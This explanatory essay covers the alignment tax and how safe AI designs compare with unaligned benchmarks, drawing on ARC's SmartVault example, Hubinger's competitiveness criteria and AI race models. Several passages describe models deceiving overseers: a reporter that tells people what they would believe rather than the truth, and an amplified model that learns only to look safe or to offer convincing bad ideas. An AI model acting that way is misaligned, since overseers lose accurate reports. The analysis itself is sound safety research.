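# Training and performance competitiveness: what a safe AI design may cost, with human-legible world models as the test case

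## What is an alignment tax, and what is a safe design measured against?

An alignment tax is what a developer gives up by building an aligned AI system, meaning one that tries to do what its operators want, instead of a comparable unaligned one. Many proposals for safer AI carry such a tax because they restrict how developers may train a system, how the system may represent the world, or what people may use it for. A constrained design is a system built under such a restriction. Its tax is the gap between it and the unaligned benchmark, which is the AI that the same developer could have built with the same resources by ignoring the restriction.

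LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, counts developer time, extra computation and lost performance as part of that gap, as well as money. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so people must either deploy an unaligned system or go without the benefits of AI. The entry places the likely case somewhere in between.

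Both of these limiting cases concern only performance, but a design that matches the benchmark at every task might still take ten times as long to train. It therefore helps to separate training competitiveness (whether a developer can afford to build the system) from performance competitiveness (whether the finished system does the work people want from it).

People also describe an alignment tax in terms of training compute, inference compute and pretraining loss. Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform while a model learns, and inference compute is the arithmetic they perform each time somebody runs the finished model. Pretraining loss is the average error of a model's predictions in its first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge body of general data such as text. A lower loss is better. A safety measure can raise one of these quantities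 and leave the others unchanged. For instance, a second AI that checks every answer adds inference compute, while a rule about a network's internal structure may raise pretraining loss for the same training compute.

### The SmartVault

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a toy example to explain why people might want to read one. In the example, a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators, protects a diamond from thieves. The actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them.

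The AI has a predictor that takes the camera's footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault could perform, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault performs them. People judge whether the outcome in predicted footage seems good, and developers train a second model to imitate those judgments. The system then searches many possible action sequences for one whose predicted footage the second model rates as good. The people judging only have to recognise a diamond sitting on its pedestal, without understanding the actions that kept it there.

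The camera footage can show a diamond when the real one is gone. Some action sequences might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the search will select such a plan as readily as one that protects the diamond. But if the predictor correctly foresees that a tampered camera will show a diamond, its internal calculations must account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about it (their quotation marks). The predictor therefore contains information that would change the owner's mind, but in a form the owner cannot use.

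One remedy is to attach a reporter to the predictor, an extra component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Developers could train the reporter on simple situations, where people can tell what happened, and hope that it still answers truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two possible reporters. The direct translator would stay truthful, because it finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers in every situation that people can judge correctly, so training on those situations cannot determine which one developers get. If a theft were well hidden, the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

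The difficulty comes from ontology mismatch, in which an AI's internal concepts fail to line up with human ones. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, describes the core problem as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A person might think of the diamond as being inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The predictor might have no entry for the diamond and instead store what occupies each point in space. A short program could translate between these two by finding the diamond among the points and picking the matching phrase. Translation gets harder if the predictor works with atoms, or with high-level regularities for which people have no words. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy internal structures that a person would not recognise as concepts at all.

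### What a readable model would change

In a human-legible world model, the parts stand for things people understand, so a person can read what the model represents as true. In the SmartVault, one part would record the diamond's location in terms the owner recognises. If the predicted footage showed a diamond on its pedestal but the recorded location was "out of the country", the owner would reject the plan without needing to know how the theft worked.

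Developers could also change the search by scoring plans on the diamond's predicted location instead of the predicted footage, so that fooling the camera would not raise a plan's score. Christiano and colleagues discuss a very simple version of this in an appendix on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers might find a single neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room, and they could then look at that neuron without needing a reporter.

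This would solve the problem of hidden knowledge, though a legible model can still be mistaken. Its readers would see what the system takes to be true, so a thief who deceived the predictor would deceive them too. The labels also have to be right. Christiano and colleagues raise the possibility of a neuron that seems to track the diamond but in fact tracks whether a human *thinks* there is a diamond. Reading that neuron would amount to using the human simulator again. They suggest that researchers could rule this out by examining how the neuron relates to others, at least when a concept sits in one neuron. This is much harder when a familiar concept is a complicated function of the whole network. A design that was legible from the start would avoid the search for where each concept is represented, but its builders would still have to show that each part is labeled correctly.

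### Why the price becomes the question

If legibility solves the problem, developers could insist on it. They could also install more sensors, or refuse to build any AI that picks plans nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues consider the last two options. Extra sensors seem worthwhile to them but may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they dislike a situation in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They object to abstaining because choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences may turn out to be very effective, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build systems that do it, even at significant risk.

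The same objection applies to a legible SmartVault that works badly or costs too much. It might outperform every human guard and still lose its customers to a vault with an opaque predictor. We therefore compare a safe design with the unaligned benchmark, rather than with a world without AI or the systems on sale today. For the SmartVault, the benchmark is a predictor that developers train on the same footage with the same computing budget, without constraining how it represents the room. Any advance in ordinary machine learning improves this benchmark, but may not carry over to the legible design.

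In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues call a solution competitive if it uses only a small amount more computation than training the unaligned benchmark. They add in a note that this extra computation should ideally grow more slowly than the benchmark's. Suppose it grew with the square root of the benchmark's training compute. A benchmark a hundred times larger would then need only ten times as much extra computation, and the tax as a share of the benchmark's compute would fall to a tenth of what it had been. If the extra computation instead grew faster than the benchmark's, the tax would be proportionally largest for the most powerful systems, where safety matters most. It is uncertain whether a human-legible world model could come near this strict standard, since the most efficient way to predict the world may not use concepts that people have.

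### Where the idea came from

The comparison is older than ARC's report. In February 2017, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published an argument on the website Arbital that is now also on the Alignment Forum as *aligning adds time*. Yudkowsky compares two projects with access to the same ideas and similar computing resources. One cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project will normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. By this rule, it would normally need at least three years if the reckless project needs two, and at least twelve if the reckless project needs ten.

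Much of the case rests on analogy. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs an unusual amount of checking. Most of a rocket's cost, according to Yudkowsky, goes into keeping it from exploding, and NASA has written almost bug-free software for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons would work faster if losing a tenth of their patients were acceptable. Yudkowsky adds that engineers who do not fully understand a system cannot tell in advance which part will fail, as the O-rings did on the Space Shuttle, so they have to reinforce all of it. People also tend to give their best case when asked for an average-case estimate, and reality often turns out worse than their worst case.

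These analogies make it plausible that reliability takes substantial extra time or money. They do not settle how much, and they mix different measures, since a hundredfold cost per line of code is not a hundredfold delay. Yudkowsky offers the 50% figure as a reasonable working premise, and it depends on assumptions that some readers will reject, including that general intelligence does not automatically bring good values. The list of where the time would go is more useful here. Developers would have to build new components for transparency and monitoring, train a separate AI to inspect the main one, and hold long conversations with the system about what it expects to happen while programmers examine its internal reasoning. In some parts of the system, they also could not "just toss in an enormous deepnet", because a huge neural network would not meet the transparency requirements. A human-legible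 world model applies that last restriction to the part of the system that makes predictions.

Yudkowsky wrote about added time rather than a tax. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk Paul Christiano gave at EA Global San Francisco in August 2019, and notes that Christiano credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano, who later co-authored the SmartVault report, described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", a gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible.

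Machine-learning researchers soon adopted the word in a narrower sense. In one use that Wiktionary records, Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that larger models do not incur significant alignment taxes. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they wanted a training procedure without one, because a tax encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. In both papers, the tax is the ability a language model loses when developers train it to behave well. Restricting a model's internal workings from the start imposes a different kind of tax, and a small tax of the first kind is only weak evidence that the second will be small.

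### Reducing the tax and paying it

Christiano's talk, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarises, also distinguished between finding ways to pay the tax and doing research to reduce it. Paying might mean persuading individual companies or governments to accept the tax, or helping groups of them to coordinate. Coordination matters because a company that pays the tax falls behind its rivals unless they pay it too.

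Christiano divided the technical work of reducing the tax into two approaches. Researchers can improve less capable algorithms that are already alignable, or they can find a way to make the most capable algorithms alignable. Either approach could produce human-legible world models. A researcher might start with a model made of understandable parts and try to make it predict as well as a large neural network, or start with the large network and try to make its contents readable.

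In Arbital's earlier *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano argues that a solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. If safe AI were also efficient, the most serious risks would be under control however badly society coordinated. The more efficiency a safe design gives up, the more coordination it needs. Christiano concludes that most of the value lies in a "good" technical solution, rather than a perfect one or one that is merely not terrible. On that view, reducing a tax is worthwhile even if it never reaches zero, because each reduction lowers the amount of goodwill or regulation the design depends on.

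The alignment tax is a limited measure. According to a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted beneath Christiano's introduction to the talk, *ai alignment landscape*, his diagram applies the tax only to alignment. Making AI competent and coping with its effects on society are separate branches, although the newsletter's writer expected coping to take extra work as well. A company could accept the whole alignment tax on its product and still leave the work of coping with its social effects to everyone else.

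*safety tax functions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the tax as a function of how capable the technology is, rather than a single number. Two common ways of talking about alignment are special cases of this function: that somebody "solves" it and can stop investing in it, and that safety takes a constant fraction of resources forever. A legible model of one room with a diamond in it might take very few more resources than an opaque one, while a legible model of a national economy could take far more, so measuring the tax on the first would be a poor way to estimate the tax on the second.

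## What do training competitiveness and performance competitiveness each ask?

Hubinger (2020) judges each proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* on four criteria, two of which concern safety. Outer alignment is whether people would like a system that pursued the training objective, and inner alignment is whether training produces a system that does pursue it. The other two criteria are training competitiveness and performance competitiveness, which Hubinger separated because "competitiveness" alone seemed unclear.

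Training competitiveness is whether "a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead" could use the training procedure "without completely throwing away that lead". Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product "would satisfy the use cases for advanced AI" if the proposal succeeds. Hubinger's example is filling the economic niches that people want filled by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

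### How large a lead is reasonable?

To be competitive in training, a team only has to keep part of its lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and the unaligned benchmark would take four months to train. A constrained design that needs twice the compute would take four months longer on the same chips, so the developer would still finish two months ahead. If the design needed three times the compute, the delay would be eight months and the rival would finish first. A richer developer could rent more chips and lose little time in either case.

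Whether a design is training competitive therefore depends on who builds it, while the Alignment Research Center's limit on extra computation is the same for every developer. A design that doubles the compute exceeds that limit but can still be training competitive for a developer with a long lead.

Hubinger gives no figure for a reasonable lead, and later writers have used very different ones. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) says the time available for safety work depends on political will. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and the US government might secure one to three. A leading AI company acting alone might have two to nine months. *What's the short timeline plan?* considers a hypothetical company that will follow a safety plan only if the delay is no more than three months.

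A government-backed lead might be long enough to cover the year or more that Yudkowsky's rule adds to a two-year project, but a company's nine-month lead would be too short. In Greenblatt's plans, the lead also has to leave time for every kind of safety work, so a constrained design that used up the whole lead in training would leave no time to test the result.

### Which uses count?

The definition of performance competitiveness does not specify which uses matter or how many a system must serve. Hubinger considers running a company, doing AI research, controlling fine movements and helping people to align the next AI system. One proposal can do well on some uses and badly on others. STEM AI, for example, would learn only from science, engineering and mathematics problems. It might cure major diseases but could not help with alignment research, because its safety depends on never modelling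 people.

Hubinger also wants a safe system to reduce existential risk, for instance by assisting with alignment research. This goal is different from filling economic niches, so a system that helped researchers align its successor could fail commercially and still do what Hubinger most wants from it. Anyone who calls a design performance competitive therefore has to say what the system is for.

### Both tests on imitative amplification

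Imitative amplification trains a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of it. The person receives a question, asks the model M smaller questions, and combines the replies into an answer. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for the person and the model working together. Developers train M to produce Amp(M)'s answer by itself. The person can then answer harder questions with the improved M, which gives M better answers to imitate, and the cycle repeats.

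In the version considered here, a person with access to an earlier version of the model also inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the developers update the target it imitates. With unlimited training, M would match what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a huge tree of people who can each pass parts of a question to the people below them.

Human answers are slow to collect, so training competitiveness depends partly on how much M can learn from each example. M can sometimes answer in the person's place, especially on questions where it is confident. Hubinger expects imitation of human language, including the images and videos embedded in it, to be competitive for highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. On this view, the proposal is training competitive if the main economic uses of AGI are cognitive. Training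 competitiveness therefore depends on which uses matter, which makes it less independent of performance competitiveness than the definitions suggest.

The inspections could also make training uncompetitive. If imitation does not naturally produce models that people can understand, M might rarely pass, and the developers would have to fix it or look for another approach while their rivals caught up. How transparent M must be depends on the inspectors' tools. The need for legibility therefore adds to the cost of training in this proposal, even though nobody has required M to have a legible world model.

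M must also compress the work of a person and several consultations into something that takes much less compute to run. Hubinger considers significant compression necessary for training competitiveness, but it could make M stronger than the systems it learned to imitate. The inspector is guaranteed to be at least as strong as those systems but is not guaranteed to be as strong as M, so the compression could weaken the proposal's safety check.

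Performance competitiveness depends on what HCH could do. If people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones, HCH's tree of people should be able to solve the hard problems people want solved. The proposal fails if some of those problems need flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce. Only the people who supply the training data need to be able to break problems down this way, and they could receive special training in it.

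This verdict applies to HCH rather than to any model that developers could train, because M would match the tree only with infinite data, model size and training time. Hubinger had earlier used "objective competitiveness" to mean how useful a system would be if it succeeded at its objective. Kokotajlo replied that a system might have an objective that makes it capable in theory but still be incapable in practice. In Hubinger's analysis of amplification, performance competitiveness keeps much of the older meaning. It describes the most that the design could achieve, so any shortfall in a real model has to count against the training.

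Some changes to the proposal affect only one of the two kinds of competitiveness. For example, developers could train M directly to satisfy the inspector instead of inspecting it from time to time. This might take much more of the inspector's attention, but it would make M more likely to pass, though M might only learn to look safe. Hubinger expects performance competitiveness to stay the same because M would still approach HCH in the limit.

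Training M to win Amp(M)'s approval, rather than to imitate it, would change both training and performance competitiveness. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so training might become more efficient, and M might find good ideas that no person would have had. M might also learn to offer bad ideas that are convincing. If their flaws took a long time to notice, the system would at first seem more competitive than it was.

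### Designs that pass only one test

A version of the SmartVault could be training competitive but not performance competitive. Suppose its builders restrict the world model to 500 labeled facts, such as where the diamond is and which doors are open. A model this small might take only a week to train, so the builders would keep almost all of their lead. But if a theft depended on something outside the 500 facts, the vault couldn't predict it or plan against it. Further training wouldn't help, because the model has no place to store the missing information.

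For the opposite case, suppose the builders train an opaque predictor and then hire specialists to identify every concept in it and rebuild each one as a labeled part. The finished copy predicts as well as the original and costs no more to run. But if the work takes fifteen years, it uses up even the longest lead in Greenblatt's plans, and developers of opaque predictors will have had the market to themselves for more than a decade.

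Real proposals are less clear-cut, though some are much stronger on one kind of competitiveness than the other. In AI safety via debate, two copies of a model argue opposing sides before a human judge. Hubinger cites a proof that sufficiently strong debaters who can cross-examine each other could convince a judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a very large class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check. This proof is strong theoretical evidence that debate is performance competitive, although no real debater is arbitrarily strong.

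Training is a more serious difficulty for debate. Relying on a human judge greatly limits how many debates a model can learn from, whereas programs that mastered Go and StarCraft by playing against themselves did not need a person to judge each game. Developers could train a second model to predict the judge's decisions, but Hubinger warns that this might create new safety or competitiveness problems. Microscope AI, in which people study a predictive model and then make decisions themselves, has roughly the opposite problem. Good predictors are competitive to train, but human understanding may not replace AI agents.

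### Hubinger's revision

Hubinger revised the criteria in 2021 as part of a framework called training stories. A training story has a training goal, which is the kind of model the developers want, and a training rationale, which is why they expect their training process to produce it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) restates the revised criteria. Training rationale competitiveness, or implementation competitiveness, is how hard the rationale is to carry out. A proposal fails this criterion if its rationale is significantly harder to carry out than those of competing alternatives, for example because it needs more compute or data. Training goal competitiveness, or performance competitiveness, is whether the desired model would be powerful enough to compete with other AI systems.

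The revision replaces the reasonable lead and the list of uses with a comparison between a proposal and its rivals. This brings both criteria closer to a comparison with the unaligned benchmark, although someone still has to decide what counts as "significantly" harder. The vault that takes fifteen years to build is performance competitive under the 2020 definition if it still does what people want from it, but it could fail the revised definition because opaque vaults would have improved in the meantime.

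How competitive a design looks also depends on which rivals it is compared with. Hubinger and colleagues propose to use language models safely by having them predict only what people would write, never what another AI would. They concede that this might require interpretability tools to check that the model is a predictor. They argue that this would not make their approach less competitive than any other *safe* approach, since all of them would need the same tools. That comparison is reasonable for choosing between safe designs, but it leaves out the cost of checking, which they all share. A developer who skipped the check would avoid that cost, so it still counts as part of the tax relative to the unaligned benchmark.

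### Two other ways to divide the cost

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published two months before Hubinger's paper, divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. A system is performance competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, and cost competitive if it is no more expensive to build or operate. It is date competitive if developers can create it sooner than its competitors, or not much later.

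Kokotajlo separates them because different kinds of competitiveness would matter in different futures. If one AI system could improve so quickly that its owner gained control of the future, the completion date would matter most, and a project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer. If AI instead spread through the economy over several decades, cost and performance would decide which designs won. In a decade of cold conflict between powerful factions, each would want the most capable AI advisers almost regardless of price. Kokotajlo offers these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

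Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

Jan Leike worked at OpenAI on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that learned from human feedback to follow instructions. His rough guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but the team could later produce a fairly good model in three months by reusing data and code. The cost and the delay can therefore both shrink with practice, although Leike warns that more capable models will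 eventually need different techniques.

| | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expense of building | Training competitiveness | Cost competitiveness | Development tax |
| Delay | Training competitiveness | Date competitiveness | Time-to-deployment tax, starting from a pretrained model |
| Expense of running | No separate term | Cost competitiveness | Performance tax, if extra computation makes up for lost ability |
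| Quality of the work | Performance competitiveness | Performance competitiveness | Performance tax |
| Comparison | A team's lead and the uses of advanced AI | Competing systems | The unaligned model |

Kokotajlo's division is the clearest about delay. A developer might have billions of dollars but only three months, or plenty of time but a small budget, and the term "training competitiveness" doesn't distinguish between these problems. Only Hubinger's division includes the size of the developer's lead in the test. It doesn't treat running costs separately, though a system that was too expensive to run would presumably fail to fill many economic niches.

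Leike's division is most useful for a company that already has a model and wants to align it. Leike suggests that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers who use a model through an API can switch easily. A much larger tax could be acceptable for AI that does alignment research. If that research would normally cost 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. But a human-legible world model would probably change pretraining itself, and Leike counts delay only after pretraining has finished.

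### Is there really only one dimension?

A reader of Hubinger's proposals objected that training and performance competitiveness are the same thing, because more training generally improves performance. On this view, a constrained design that performs badly just needs more training, and designs differ only in how efficiently they turn resources into performance.

One reply was that developers pay for training once, whereas people who use a worse system lose a little every time they use it. This matters for a company's accounts, but it does not defeat the objection, since enough extra training would remove the recurring loss too. Another reply was that performance eventually levels off in most training setups. Hubinger's critic accepted this for individual models but not for families of models, because developers can move to a larger model, as OpenAI did when it followed GPT-2 with GPT-3.

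Research on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, now gives a more precise picture. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a formula that earlier researchers introduced for the performance $R$ of a language model after training with an amount of compute $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting performance and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and $B$ controls how sharply performance rises. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) explains that $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ mainly affect efficiency, while $A$ sets the performance reachable with very large amounts of compute. It also shows one run that improves much faster than another but levels off at a lower performance.

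Suppose two designs both start at 0.2, with $B$ equal to 1. The constrained design has a ceiling of 0.6 and reaches half of its gain with one unit of compute. The unconstrained design has a ceiling of 0.8 and reaches half of its gain with ten units. With one unit each, the constrained design is ahead, at 0.40 against about 0.25. With 100 units each, it is behind, at about 0.60 against 0.75. More training will not close that gap, so choosing between the designs based on a test with one unit of compute would have led to the wrong choice.

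However, the ceiling may be too far away to matter. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, performance usually levels off only far beyond what most projects with limited compute can reach. Before then, a simpler law fits well: performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Its predictions for up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

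A constrained design could still perform worse in practice under the simpler law, even though that law has no ceiling and so seems to favour the objection. Suppose the design gains half as much from each doubling of compute as the benchmark does, and both start from the same point. To match the benchmark's gain from a 100-fold increase in compute, the constrained design would need a 10,000-fold increase. In principle this makes the design less competitive only in training, but no developer could afford that much compute for a large system.

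Other ceilings come from the design itself, and a larger model does not raise them. Even with infinite training, imitative amplification would only reach HCH. The approach in *Conditioning Predictive Models* has a similar limit, which Hubinger and colleagues call the "max human" level, roughly what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They think this may be enough if the first transformative models fall below that level and can help align their successors, but they do not claim that the approach works for arbitrarily capable systems. A vault that can represent only 500 facts has a much lower ceiling.

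Christiano's more practical reason for usually treating cost and performance as one measure is that developers can generally trade one for the other a little at a time. A single percentage of overhead can then describe how far a design falls short. He knows of few exceptions. Even with nuclear weapons, one can ask how much more an equally destructive conventional bombing campaign would cost.

Kokotajlo answered that the exchange rate varies too much between scenarios. Being twice as capable might be worth the same as a 75% price cut in a gradually changing economy, but a 99% cut in a conflict between factions that depend on their AI advisers. Kokotajlo would therefore report extra compute and extra ability separately. Christiano acknowledges that his measure works best for small differences, because spending a thousand times more on a technology is rarely possible and would change it in ways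 that are hard to predict. A single percentage could describe a legible world model that was nearly as good as an opaque one, but would mean almost nothing for one that needed a thousand times the compute to catch up.

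## Must a safe design be competitive to be worth building?

The usual argument for requiring a safe design to be competitive is that several developers can build advanced AI, and if the safe design costs much more, at least one of them will choose a cheaper, unsafe one. An unsafe system can harm everybody, including people who chose a safe one. On this view, an expensive safe design does not prevent the harm, however well it works for the developer who pays for it.

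The third step holds for systems that could escape their developers' control or help someone attack others, but not for every system. A SmartVault that loses its diamond, for example, mainly hurts the owner who bought it, so a careful customer is protected whatever other people buy.

The second step has some support from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. Experts told Fortune (2026) that a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. This evidence comes partly from interested parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and companies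 may find it convenient to believe that they cannot slow down. The evidence also concerns only delay, which is one part of an alignment tax.

Hubinger makes the same case using a proposal to do nothing, which is perfectly safe in that it cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but leaves the world as it would have been anyway. Hubinger therefore wants a safe system to help reduce existential risk. It might do so by helping with alignment research, by showing others how to build safe AI, or by giving its owners a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough power to determine what happens next. A slow, expensive demonstration could still teach other developers something, but a system that had to hold off unsafe rivals would need to be nearly as strong as they are.

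### How much could a slightly weaker AI protect?

Christiano's (2019) strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain flexible influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain a similar amount. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from game theory, where one player can sometimes do at least as well as another by copying the other's strategy. If the assumption holds, people who start with most of the world's resources and have aligned AIs should keep most of the influence, even if some unaligned AIs exist.

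How much an alignment tax weakens this conclusion depends on whether the tax recurs. Suppose aligned and unaligned AIs start with equal resources. If the aligned side loses 10% once, its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. If instead unaligned AIs double their resources every year while aligned ones multiply theirs by only 1.8, the aligned share falls to about 26% after ten years and 11% after twenty. A safe AI that is somewhat weaker than its rivals can therefore still protect most of what people have, as long as the weakness does not compound.

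In the comments on Christiano's post, the alignment writer Wei Dai doubted that people could copy an unaligned AI's strategies so easily. Christiano wants AIs to be corrigible, which here means respecting their users' short-term wishes, including the wish to stay in control. Wei Dai objected that such an AI would also defer to its users' mistakes, and that people might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to adopt it. Christiano answered that the relevant wish is less like "start a car company" and more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". The AI could then work out which resources were worth having.

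Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow idea of short-term preferences when arguing for safety and a broad one when arguing for competitiveness. This matters for legible designs because a SmartVault is easier to trust if its owner approves only plans whose reasons they can follow, but that rules out any plan too complicated to explain.

The assumption can also fail when both sides are equally capable. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai describes a game between two players, A and B. Each values its own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0. A values B's victory at 2, but B values A's victory at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If A passes, B gets the same options, with B winning if the button works. If both pass, each has an even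 chance of winning.

B would press the button, because pressing is worth 60% of 3, or 1.8, and an even chance of winning is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so A values passing at 60% of 2, or 1.2. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders, despite having the same button and the first chance to press it. People who care about avoiding a catastrophe could lose in this way to an AI that does not, and a more capable safe AI would not necessarily help them.

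*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment by Lukas Finnveden, lists other disadvantages. AIs and institutions may be easier to build if success at their goals is easy to check, and simple goals may be easier to coordinate around. Human values are neither simple nor easy to check, so a safe design might need to be more than competitive to make up for these disadvantages.

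### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how much safety a developer would choose when safety slows it down. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

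A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI succeeds, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ the teams do not care which team succeeds, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Consider first the case where no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The loss is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Since each team wins one time in $n$, this is $\varepsilon/n$. The two balance when

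$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about its own AI causing a disaster. The gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team always wins, but it must give up enough safety that the runner-up has no reason to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$. The runner-up's payoff would then be about $s - \Delta$, compared with $s(1 - e)$ if it lets the leader win. Overtaking doesn't benefit the runner-up as long as $s$ is no more than $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses $s = \Delta/e$, or complete safety if its lead is at least $e$.

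With $\mu = 2$, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In this model, it is always safest for teams to know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader takes risks when it can see a rival close behind. Adding teams increases the danger in most cases, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

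The model also gives a rough upper limit on the alignment tax that teams would accept. Suppose capabilities run from 0 to 1 and complete safety lowers a team's score by $t$, which is the same race with $\mu = 1/t$. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all $n$ teams choose complete safety whenever $t$ is at most $1/(en)$. The tax therefore doesn't have to be zero, but the limit falls as the number of teams grows. Two bitter rivals ($e = 1$) would accept a tax as large as half the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, while five would accept only a fifth of it.

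When capabilities are public, the leader chooses complete safety if its lead is at least $et$, the enmity multiplied by the safety tax. With full enmity, the lead must be at least as large as the whole tax, a condition that closely resembles Hubinger's test for training competitiveness. If enmity is 0.5, a lead half as large is enough, because the runner-up would rather lose to a safe AI than win with a dangerous one. Hubinger's test does not account for rivals' preferences.

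These results assume that teams choose once and that only the winner's AI matters. They also assume that teams can choose any level of safety, but a developer deciding whether to use a legible world model may have only two options.

### When safety gets cheaper or rivals can respond

In later models, developers divide a budget between safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses such a model to study the price of computation. Spending on safety determines the chance of disaster, and spending on performance determines how a developer compares with its rivals. Jensen and colleagues calculate the equilibria numerically and find that subsidizing the more careful developers reliably makes the race safer only if they are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

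Making AI systems easier to align may reduce risk less than expected, because developers may use the improvement to pursue more performance, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive model from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lets users explore what happens after a breakthrough that makes many systems easier to align. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough. A safe design that sacrifices little competitiveness is easier to adopt, but the developer still decides how much risk to take with it.

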